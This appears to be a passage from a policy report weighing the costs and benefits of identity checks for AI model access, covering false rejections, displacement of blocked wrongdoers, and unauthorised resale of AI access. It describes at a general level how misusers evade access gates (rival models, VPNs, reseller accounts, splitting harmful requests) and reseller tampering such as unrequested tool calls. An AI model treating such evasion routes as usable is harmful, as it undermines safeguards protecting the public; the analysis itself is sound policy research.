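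The households that lost food in the trial were those that had not prepared for the new rule, perhaps because they had never heard about it or could not get to an office in time. The effect would probably differ in size for AI users, who are richer on average and apply online. But any company that adds a requirement for existing customers should expect some honest ones to miss the deadline.

### Who stopped applying when offices closed?

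The Indonesian programme that made poor families travel and queue for money reached a poorer group of recipients. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found the opposite effect for US disability benefits when the Social Security Administration closed local offices where staff helped people apply.

Offices do not close at random, so the researchers compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office would close later. Both groups of areas were near offices that the government eventually closed, so differences between them are easier to attribute to the closure itself.

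Applications fell by about 10 percent in the areas affected by closures, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. For example, if 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded, 90 would apply after a closure and 42 would succeed. If the ten missing applications had succeeded at the usual rate, the area would have lost five awards, but it lost eight. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or some of those who still applied failed because nobody had helped them with the forms. In both cases, the extra friction excluded eligible people more than ineligible ones.

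The largest falls were among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices, which had to serve everyone who used to go to the closed one, seems to have mattered more than distance.

The effect of friction depends on whether it is harder for the people a programme wants to exclude or for those it wants to include. Friction helped in Indonesia because the richer families expected to fail the asset test, so they had little reason to queue. In the United States, applying for disability benefits means gathering medical evidence and completing long forms, and friction hurt because this is harder for many of the people who need the money most.

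We can't assume that an identity check would deter 10 percent of applicants, as an office closure did, because the check takes only minutes. But the study does suggest that removing human help can change who gets through as well as how many. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed check. An honest applicant whose name includes an accent that the software cannot read has no practice at getting past the problem, while a professional criminal may have practised with several documents.

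### Faces that the software misreads

Face-matching software can wrongly reject a document's true owner or accept someone else (a false match). People often fail to distinguish between these two errors when they say the software works badly for some groups.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US standards institute NIST, is the most comprehensive test of face recognition software. It covers 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. With good photographs, they were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women, children and old people. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, so the gaps probably depend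 partly on the photographs used in training.

False rejections varied much less than false matches. The gaps between groups were usually smaller than a factor of three, and they differed from one algorithm to another. The largest gap NIST found, in false matches, would therefore make it easier for somebody else to open an account with a Nigerian developer's stolen passport, rather than stop the developer from opening one. The developer might discover this only when told that their one permitted verification had already been used.

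A later trial came closer to what applicants face because it tested whole products rather than matching software alone. For the US General Services Administration, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues asked 3,991 people to try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document (*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*, 2024).

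Two of the five products treated all the groups equally, within the margin of error. A third rejected Black people and those with darker skin more often. A fourth did better for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders than for others. So a company cannot assume its own check is fair just because a competitor's is.

The overall error rates may matter even more. One of the two products that treated groups equally still rejected 10.5 percent of genuine applicants, give or take 4.5 points. The earlier example of a check on a million users assumed that false rejection would exclude only 2 percent. If the rate were 10.5 percent and nobody got a second chance, the check would exclude about 135,000 legitimate users instead of 50,000, including those who abandon it. That is about 4,500 exclusions for each harm prevented, up from 1,667.

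Letting applicants retry could lower the figure substantially. If failures were pure chance, only about 1 percent of applicants would fail twice. But some causes, such as a badly worn licence, would still be there on the second attempt. If half of the failures had a lasting cause, more than 5 percent of genuine applicants would fail however often they tried.

The applicant's equipment matters too. In *Demographic effects in facial recognition and their dependence on image acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested 11 camera systems on 363 people. Matches were slower and less certain for people with darker skin, but the size of the gap depended on the camera. An applicant with a cheap phone in a dim room could therefore have more trouble than the trials suggest.

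NIST tested six algorithms that estimate age from a selfie in *Age Estimation and Verification* (2024) and found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Anthropic also accepts a document as proof of age, so a wrong estimate matters much less for a 25-year-old woman with a passport than for one without.

### Who would fail an AI company's check?

Several groups cannot pass identity checks under the companies' rules. The next table separates what those rules establish from what must be inferred from other evidence.

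| Group | What the companies' rules establish | What is inference | Would more accurate software help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a current physical photo ID | They cannot pass the standard document check | How many of them want a capability that requires it | No |
| Residents of unsupported countries | They cannot qualify, whatever their documents | How many would use the models, and how much they lose | No |
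| Researchers without an institution | They cannot apply for several biology and security tiers | How many there are, and what work they give up | No |
| People who will not hand over face data | They cannot pass when the company asks for a selfie | How many refuse | No |
| People whose face or document the software misreads | Some can retry or ask for a review | That the gaps found in government trials also occur here | Yes |

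Better software would help only the last group. The others would fail even a flawless check, because the company asks for something they don't have or won't give.

**People without accepted ID** are probably a small share of would-be AI users in rich countries. The US estimates suggest about 1 percent of adult citizens have no government photo ID, and people who use AI at work are more likely than average to have one. The share with a temporary ID problem is probably larger, since it includes anyone waiting for a renewal or using a new surname. These are inferences from the general population, and a company could check them by asking rejected applicants what went wrong.

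**Residents of unsupported countries** are by far the largest group. China alone has about 1.4 billion people, more than three times the number of adults without ID worldwide. A Chinese graduate student with a valid passport cannot get approval while living in Shanghai. OpenAI accepts residence permits from supported countries, so an Iranian engineer in Toronto may be able to get approval with a Canadian one. But population figures greatly overstate the loss, because many residents would never have opened an account and those in China have capable domestic models.

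Some of these exclusions are deliberate. A government may have good reasons to keep a military laboratory from using a frontier model. But the student in Shanghai is excluded because it is easier to judge a whole class than each member of it, which is also why a Croatian exporter lost a correspondent bank.

**Researchers without an institution** include retired scientists, freelance security testers and people between jobs. The application pages for GPT-Rosalind and the higher security tiers accept only organisations, which is unusually clear evidence that these researchers are excluded. Nobody has published a count of them. Some may turn to resellers, and others may borrow a former colleague's affiliation, which would make the company's records less accurate.

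**People who refuse to hand over face data** have understandable reasons. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a breach. In October 2025, the chat service Discord reported that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from a company handling its customer support. Some had submitted their documents to appeal a decision about their age.

No good figure exists for how many people would give up a useful service to avoid taking a selfie. The FDIC found that 33.9 percent of US households without a bank account gave greater privacy as a reason, though only 5.1 percent called it the main one. This suggests that many people dislike being identified but few stay away mainly for that reason. The finding may not apply to selfies, since wanting privacy from a bank is different from not wanting to share an image of one's face.

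People who refuse an identity check can still get the policy changed. In February 2022, after widespread objections, the US tax authority said it would stop requiring a facial recognition check for new online accounts. Taxpayers could complain to a legislature, an option that customers of an AI company don't have.

There are a few documented cases of legitimate users being shut out of AI models, but no figures for how often this happens. OpenAI admitted that it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of its own technical fault. In 2025, developers complained on OpenAI's public forum that their valid documents had failed its check. These complaints are evidence that failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because people whose documents worked had no reason to post.

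### What does losing access cost?

Failing an identity check currently does most people little harm. They can usually keep using the ordinary chatbot, since OpenAI lets applicants who fail keep the access they already had, and they can also try a rival company. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may hardly notice the difference between the best model and the second-best.

Suddenly losing a tool that one relies on is more disruptive. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways around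 the block rose at the same time.

Some programmers may have spent those two days finding another way to reach ChatGPT instead of writing code, which could help explain a fall that seems implausibly large for a chatbot only four months old. The study therefore measures disruption better than it measures the value of having ChatGPT. Someone who fails an identity check because their passport has expired could find it harder to regain access, since using a different internet address wouldn't help. However, people now have many more models to choose from than Italians had in 2023.

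The loss is larger for people who need a restricted capability and have no close substitute. Suppose, for illustration, that a security tester earns $800 a day and the best model would save her three days of work a month. If she is shut out and a weaker model saves her only one day, she loses two days a month, worth $1,600. A student shut out of the same model might lose half an hour.

Identity checks can also harm a developer's customers. If a small company builds a tutoring service on a model and then fails a new check, its pupils lose the service even though nobody asked them for identification. The exporters in eastern Europe were similarly harmed by checks on their banks.

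Losing a bank account is in several ways worse than losing access to an AI model. People need to receive wages and pay rent, and those without an account often have to use awkward substitutes. The FDIC found that 26.3 percent of households without a bank account used money orders, compared with 7.2 percent of those with one, and nearly all of them used money orders to pay bills. Most people can still do without a frontier model. Banking customers also have more legal protection in some places. EU law, for example, gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, while no comparable rule entitles people to an AI account.

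Delay can be worse in AI than in banking, however, because an AI model may be the best available for only a few months, while a basic bank account stays much the same. A researcher who spends two of those months appealing a rejection has lost much of the benefit. For a security team, the delay could also give attackers time to find a flaw first.

Exclusion from AI would become more like exclusion from banking if the same people failed every company's identity checks. Anthropic uses Persona for its identity checks, and OpenAI uses the same firm to check businesses that apply for Daybreak. If more companies came to rely on one firm's software, a person whose face or document it misread could be turned away by all of them. Each company would then underestimate the harm done by its own mistakes, because the people it wrongly rejected would have much worse alternatives than it assumed.

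## Do blocked wrongdoers stop or go elsewhere?

Some blocked wrongdoers give up and others find another route, depending mostly on how easily they can reach an alternative. When a car park or street becomes harder to steal from, most of the prevented crime usually does not reappear nearby. But when Pornhub and some other pornography sites restricted access in several US states, about four-fifths of the time people had spent on them shifted to other sites or continued through tools that disguise a user's location. Misuse of an ordinary chatbot is probably more like the pornography case, because a rival model is as easy to reach as a rival website.

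### Ways around a barrier

Suppose a city posts guards at a car park where thieves break into cars. A thief might go to another car park, return after the guards have gone home, steal from delivery vans instead, copy the owners' electronic keys so that the guards notice nothing wrong, or take up shoplifting. Criminologists call these displacement by place, time, target, method and type of crime, respectively. If the police arrest the thief, someone else may start stealing there.

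Someone misusing AI has similar choices. A fraudster banned by one company can open an account with another, wait for a rival to release an equally good model, pick victims who are easier to fool without AI, or split a harmful request into parts that look innocent.

The symbol d is the share of blocked harm that happens anyway, not the share of blocked attackers who continue. If a company blocks ten attackers, and eight of them move to a weaker model that lets each do half as much damage, d is 40 percent, not 80. It can exceed 100 percent, for example if attackers move from a company that monitors its users to a service that doesn't, and do more damage there.

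A barrier can also prevent crime outside the area it protects, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thieves may not know where the guards' patrol ends, or may decide that the whole neighbourhood is no longer worth the trouble. If the guards prevent ten thefts in the car park and two more in the next street, d is minus 20 percent. A fraudster who loses an account for requesting malware might stop asking any AI model for help, wrongly assuming that all the companies share their records.

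### Does crime move around the corner?

The fullest review of displacement is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). It covers 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. Guerette and Bowers drew 574 observations from these evaluations and found that crime had moved elsewhere in 26 percent of them and that protection had spread beyond the project in 27 percent.

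The 26 percent is how often researchers found any displacement, not an estimate of d, which is how much of the crime moved. Guerette and Bowers examined the amount in 13 studies with suitable data and found that displacement, when it occurred, tended to be smaller than the gains. So d was usually below 100 percent, and sometimes below zero.

Later reviews agree. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that the benefits of measures such as extra patrols and crackdowns spread to nearby areas at least as often as crime did. An evidence map by the research funder 3ie rates confidence in that review as low. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which identified 43 studies of areas larger than crime hot spots, reached a similar conclusion.

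Interviews with offenders help explain these results. When Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something prevented a burglary, only 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, sex workers told another researcher they had stopped working because the obvious alternative area was too far away.

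Displacement and a large benefit can also occur together. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars gradually switched to front doors and other ways in, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

### Why burglary may be a poor guide to AI misuse

A fraudster who moves to another chatbot can paste in the same request, whereas a burglar who moves to an unfamiliar district has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away.

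The reviews also offer the least evidence on the kinds of displacement that matter most for AI. Most evaluators looked for the same crime in the surrounding streets. Only 5 percent of the examinations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned displacement in time, but 36 percent of those found it, compared with 23 percent of those that looked for displacement by place. Evaluators may have looked for displacement in time mainly where they expected it, which would inflate the 36 percent figure. Still, attackers who wait six months for a rival's model are displacing their crime in time, and the burglary evidence gives little reason to think such displacement is rare.

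Many street thieves also act on impulse, whereas someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has a budget and staff, and may treat an obstacle that would stop a thief as a routine expense.

Access checks probably prevent some AI misuse rather than just moving it elsewhere. The criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if everyone removed all their existing security. It obviously would, so security must prevent some crime as well as moving it. Likewise, if every AI company dropped all its checks tomorrow, some people who currently can't be bothered to get around them would probably start misusing the models.

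### What happened when payment cards got chips?

Payment fraud is closer to AI misuse, since much of it is organised and happens online. The magnetic stripe on an old payment card holds fixed data, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a useful copy is much harder to make. In October 2015, card networks began making US shops without chip readers pay for many counterfeit-card losses, which gave shops a strong reason to adopt them.

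According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Over the same year, remote card fraud, which requires only the card's details, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud increased.

Growth in online shopping explains part of the rise. The US Census Bureau estimated that online sales grew by about 15 percent in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have risen by about $0.5 billion, which leaves $0.7 billion unexplained. If all of that came from thieves who moved online because of chips, it would offset almost nine-tenths of the $0.8 billion drop in in-person fraud.

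That is probably too high. Remote fraud might have outgrown online shopping anyway, for instance because hackers had stolen more card details. In-person fraud might also have kept rising without chips. If it would have reached $4.2 billion, chips prevented $1.3 billion of it, and the unexplained $0.7 billion would replace only a little over half of that. One year of national totals isn't enough to tell which figure is right, but either suggests more displacement than the burglary studies do.

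### Europe's second lock on payments

Since 2020, European law has required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) says the requirement has helped reduce fraud. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* says that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially for cards.

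One way criminals seem to have adapted is by using payments that the strong authentication rule doesn't cover. Card fraud rates were 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Payments abroad might be riskier anyway, so the rule may explain only part of that gap.

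The other is to trick the customer into making the payment. Suppose a caller claiming to be from the bank persuades a retired teacher to move her savings to a "safe" account. She enters her own password and code, so the authentication works, but she still loses the money. The EBA and the European Central Bank report that this manipulation is growing. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts the growth in 2024 at 24 percent for fraudulent bank transfers but only 4 percent for card fraud.

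Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments. That percentage is too heavily rounded to show whether fraud grew faster than payments did. The totals also don't show whether the people now tricking customers used to steal card details. But they do show how a check can keep working against the fraud it was built for while losses elsewhere increase. An AI company that counted only the forged passports it caught could miss attackers who paid honest people to pass the check for them.

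### Where did the drug money go?

After 2012, US authorities punished banks much more heavily for weak controls on money laundering. The best-known case was a $1.9 billion settlement with HSBC. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) used data from 2010 to 2016 to compare counties that the government had designated as major drug-trafficking areas with other counties.

Deposits in the drug-trafficking counties rose by about 2 percent relative to those elsewhere, though they should have fallen if the crackdown had driven large amounts of drug money out of the banks. Small banks there, which spend far more on compliance relative to their size, lost deposits, and large banks gained them. The deposit figures don't show whether drug money moved to the large banks along with everyone else's or left the banks while legitimate deposits grew.

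Ağca and colleagues looked for the money elsewhere. Launderers often mix criminal cash with the takings of restaurants and bars, but cash-heavy businesses in the drug-trafficking counties shrank after the crackdown. Criminals could also have bought houses, since buyers who paid cash through a company could usually hide their identities until at least 2016. House prices did rise, but they rose most in poorer areas, which is more consistent with easier access to credit than with criminals buying mansions.

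The share of suspicious activity reports that came from these counties rose from 74 percent in 2012 to about 80 percent in the next two years. The rise may be because large banks got better at spotting launderers, filed more reports to protect themselves, or took on more criminal customers. Recorded crimes such as murder, robbery and theft did not noticeably change.

The evidence that money left the banks is clearer in Colombia. In 2008, its government ordered banks to build systems for detecting laundered money. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found in *Drug money and bank lending* that deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking.

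In a working paper version of the study, Slutzky and colleagues used past cocaine seizures to measure each municipality's exposure to the drug trade. Deposits had been growing by 9.5 percent a year. After enforcement tightened, they grew about 1.2 percentage points more slowly in a municipality with exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between municipalities). The decline became noticeable only about 18 months after the rule, when prosecutors began receiving far more money-laundering cases. As with shell company providers, enforcement seems to have mattered more than the rule itself.

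Slutzky and colleagues conclude that less money was being laundered, rather than just moved to banks in quieter towns. Colombians' financial claims in places with a high risk of laundering, such as Jersey and Switzerland, fell by about 37 percent relative to claims in lower-risk countries. If launderers had only changed towns, they should have sent as much abroad as before.

That is stronger evidence against a move to another bank branch than against a move away from banks. The working paper suggests that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining. Colombia's comptroller found that 63 percent of the mining sector was operating illegally by 2011, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. But the price of gold rose more than fivefold over that decade, which would have attracted illegal miners anyway. The efforts against cocaine production had no discernible effect, according to the working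 paper, so traffickers presumably still had plenty of money to launder.

### What people did when websites asked for their age

Age checks on pornography sites are the closest online test of whether blocked users stop or go elsewhere. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to verify that users are adults. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Two of its largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. People in the blocked states could switch to a rival or use a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

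Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied how Google searches changed after states passed age-verification laws, in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*. They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the method that gives the most striking result. For each state with a law, they combined data from states without one to estimate how searches would have changed without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 percent, searches for the main site that didn't were up 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent.

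The 51% fall and the 48% rise have different bases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that almost nobody stopped. If the complying site started with 1,000 searches and its rival with 200, the first lost 510 and the second gained 96. If both started with 1,000, the rival gained about 480. Google's public data show relative interest rather than numbers of searches, so we can't use them to distinguish these cases.

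Search data also miss people who type a site's address directly, and they don't separate children from adults. Google locates searches by internet address, so someone using a VPN may seem to be in another state. Lang and colleagues found that searches closely tracked visits to the sites between 2020 and 2025, but a VPN could distort both measures.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided most of these problems. It used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to tracking. The records gave each device a fixed home location, so a visit was counted in the right state even if the person was using a VPN.

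Before the restrictions, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular pornography sites, including 2.39 minutes on sites that later complied with the laws. The table shows what happened to those 2.39 minutes in the second month after Pornhub closed.

| What happened | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the complying sites, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
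| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

About 80 percent of the restricted viewing continued. Total viewing on the 25 sites fell by only about 10 percent, because half of it had been on sites that never complied.

The VPN users could count towards either c, the share of people a gate stops, or d, the share of those people who find another route. If they count as blocked people who found another route, c is 100 percent and d is about 80 percent. If they count as people the gate never stopped, c is 41 percent and d is 50 percent, because half of the viewing that actually left the complying sites went to rivals. Either way, the gate prevented about 21 percent of the viewing. Counting VPN users in both c and d would make the gate look much less effective than it was.

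A VPN can get around a location block, but not a check that requires a passport and a matching face. A document check should therefore stop more people at the first attempt, and its success would depend more on whether they could find another AI model or borrow someone's account.

These findings call for caution because the researchers couldn't see private browsing and inferred VPN use from visits that should have been impossible. Most of the devices were desktops, although people watch most pornography on phones. All the participants were adults, and those aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. Unlike wrongdoers, most participants were looking for something legal and free, so they had little reason to fear getting caught and could try another site without paying.

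### Does it help if more sites comply?

Age checks were more widespread in Britain. They became compulsory on 25 July 2025, and all ten of the country's most popular pornography sites now have them, as do most of the top 100, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). British users therefore had fewer easy alternatives than Americans did.

Britain's early figures look better than the American ones. BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports an estimate from Ofcom, the British regulator, that visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in three months. Pornhub claimed a much larger fall of 77% in its own UK visitors, which suggests that many of them went to other sites or used VPNs. According to Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before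 the checks to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November.

VPN use may have exaggerated the British drop of a third. If Brown and colleagues had located people by internet address, their figures would have missed the VPN users, and viewing on the 25 sites would have seemed to fall by about 41 percent instead of 10. British VPN use later fell, though, which suggests that some people got tired of the workaround. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* presents its results as early findings.

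Britain's experience supports the idea that an access control works better when the closest substitutes have one too, but it doesn't show how much better.

### How much AI misuse would move?

Few blocked wrongdoers should go elsewhere when the substitutes are poor, finding one takes effort, and the person acted on impulse. A teenager who asks a chatbot for help hacking a school account may soon lose interest if asked for a passport. Switching should be more common among people with money, skill and time when a substitute is nearly as good. A criminal group, for example, can pay somebody to test every available model and buy accounts from resellers.

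The group's options also depend on the capability it needs. It could write scam emails with many models, including ones it can download. But if only two companies had a model that could reliably find new flaws in banking software, and both checked their customers, the group might have to wait, and d would stay low until a substitute appeared.

The next table gives plausible ranges for d over a gate's first few months. The ranges are judgements based on evidence from crime, payments and age checks, since nobody has measured displacement between AI models. The last column applies them to the earlier example, in which a check on one sensitive capability blocked 30 attackers and lost about 500 legitimate users.

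| Who is blocked | How good the substitutes are | Plausible d | Exclusions per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individuals | Poor | 10–40% | 19–28 |
| Impulsive individuals | Close | 50–80% | 33–83 |
| Organised groups | Poor | 40–80% | 28–83 |
| Organised groups | Close | 80–95% | 83–333 |

For a check on a whole general-purpose model, a defensible estimate is that 50 to 90 percent of blocked wrongdoers go elsewhere. Most of what such a model does has close substitutes, so the share is more likely to be near the American pornography result than the burglary results. At 80 percent, the general gate in the earlier example would exclude about 4,200 legitimate users for each harm prevented, compared with 1,667 at 50 percent. For a capability that few models have, 20 to 80 percent is more reasonable, with the higher values applying to organised attackers.

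A company can't narrow these ranges from its own records, because an attacker who goes elsewhere looks the same as one who gives up. But it may not need a precise figure. For the sensitive capability, raising d from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the number of users lost per prevented harm by two and a half, which is much less than the fiftyfold difference between that gate and the general one. Precision matters more as d approaches 100 percent. Going from 80 to 95 percent multiplies the number by another four, and at 100 percent the gate excludes honest people without preventing any harm.

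## How much AI access is resold to people the gates exclude?

People an AI company turns away can often buy access from a reseller, usually for far less than the official price. Nobody has measured the whole trade, but parts of it are very large. Figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attribute about 190 million unauthorised exchanges with Claude to five Chinese laboratories, which generally gained access through resellers. Resale has made regional bans on ordinary models fairly easy to get around, but there is much less evidence of it for the most restricted models. Many buyers get worse answers, lose their accounts or have strangers read their prompts.

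### How resale works

A reseller holds accounts with an AI company and sells other people access to them. The buyer's software sends each request to the reseller's server, which forwards it through one of those accounts and returns the answer. The AI company sees the reseller's account and usually can't tell who sent the request. Some intermediaries are legitimate, such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account and discloses where it sends requests.

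The unauthorised trade is most visible in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations" that operate openly and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. Their customers include professors, students, programmers, companies and smaller resellers who buy in bulk. The stations usually charge 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic. Okta, a company that sells sign-up security, found similar discounts at services advertised on forums and messaging apps.

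Unlike most forbidden products, resold AI access can be cheaper than the legal version, because resellers often pay little or nothing for it. They collect the free credits that AI companies give new customers, split one flat-price subscription among several people, or pay with stolen cards. According to Qian, they may also deliver a cheaper model than advertised, use up more of the customer's allowance than necessary, or sell records of customers' conversations.

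The discounts also mean that many buyers may be trying to save money rather than get past a gate. A student in Ohio who could open a Claude account in five minutes might still use a reseller for the lower price, and removing every identity check would not change that.

### How large is the market?

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said the labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

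In September, Anthropic named more laboratories and reported much larger numbers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
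| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given | – |

The September total is more than ten times February's, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

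These are a competitor's accusations, which outsiders can't check without Anthropic's records. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics called the complaint hypocritical, because AI developers train their own models on copyrighted work. Others suspected Anthropic of seeking tighter rules for its Chinese rivals. These objections are about Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, not whether the accounts existed.

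Qian argues that the focus on a few laboratories misses a much larger market of ordinary users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on these users. Zhang and colleagues searched the public code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 that called a language model through an API. Twenty-one of these (23 percent) used at least one reseller that hid where its access came from and served regions that the AI companies don't. This is the closest available figure to a market share, but it covers only researchers who publish their code. They then searched other public code for the same resellers and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China.

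Other counts are weaker evidence of the number of buyers. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access, such as a chatbot's website, into an unofficial API. The projects drew on 64 services, almost all of which forbid at least one of the practices involved. Developers created 93 percent of the projects in 2026, including 91 in September.

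But half the projects had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and someone can run the software without reselling access. The projects drew most often on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download, so many of these users probably want free computing rather than a model they can't otherwise get.

The operators of one reseller, Poison Claude, accidentally left its customer count exposed, and Okta found that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. To turn any of these numbers into a share of all AI use, we would also need to know how much of each company's traffic comes through resellers' accounts.

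### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They asked questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways, then compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on known models, the method wrongly flagged correctly labelled models 3 percent of the time, so we would expect fewer than one false alarm in 24 cases.

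Replies from two resellers advertising GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the replies matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, correctly answered 84 percent of medical exam questions through Google's own API, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Qian cites this as evidence that the resellers swapped in other models, but replies from all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have changed the model's instructions or settings, or sent only some requests to another model.

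A researcher who relied on one of these services could unknowingly publish false results. When Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini 2.5 Flash into giving harmful answers, the resold versions scored as less harmful than the official one, so a researcher testing the model through a reseller would have concluded that it was safer than it was.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models at 20 resellers by asking 25 difficult factual questions about five times each and comparing the answers with those from the official APIs. The answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. Claude Opus 5 got 41 percent of the answers right at the worst reseller and 100 percent through Anthropic.

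However, price is an unreliable guide. If price made no difference, a gap at least as large as seven to two would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. The absence of a flag also proves little. In simulations, a reseller that sent a quarter of its requests for GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna escaped detection 96 percent of the time.

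Wu and colleagues also checked the resellers' billing. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could compare charges with account balances at six resellers, and one had charged for the extra tokens. Such charges could cancel out a large discount. If a reseller charges a tenth of the official price per token but counts a 1,000-token prompt as 10,000 tokens, the customer saves nothing on that prompt.

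The nonrandom sample included only services with English interfaces that accepted cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent every request from the United States. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often customers of Chinese transfer stations get cheated.

### Who else sees the prompts?

A reseller can read everything its customers send, such as a lawyer's draft contract or a company's source code. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling these records, although Qian could not confirm how common such sales are. Anthropic's September report supports part of this account. In it, Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of secretly running a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations.

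Some people's prompts reach strangers even though they never chose a reseller. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, unknowingly exposed working login details for several major Chinese firms.

Resellers can also alter the model's responses. Wu and colleagues told the models not to make tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to take an action such as opening a file or running a command. Four resellers returned tool calls anyway. If the customer's software ran them automatically, a dishonest reseller could interfere with the customer's computer. The researchers found no harmful additions in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding requests, but they cite another study that found malicious edits in tests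 of AI agents with access to tools and passwords.

A cheated customer has little hope of a refund. Of the 17 services Zhang and colleagues studied, individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15, and four had shut down by the time the paper appeared.

### Biologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve

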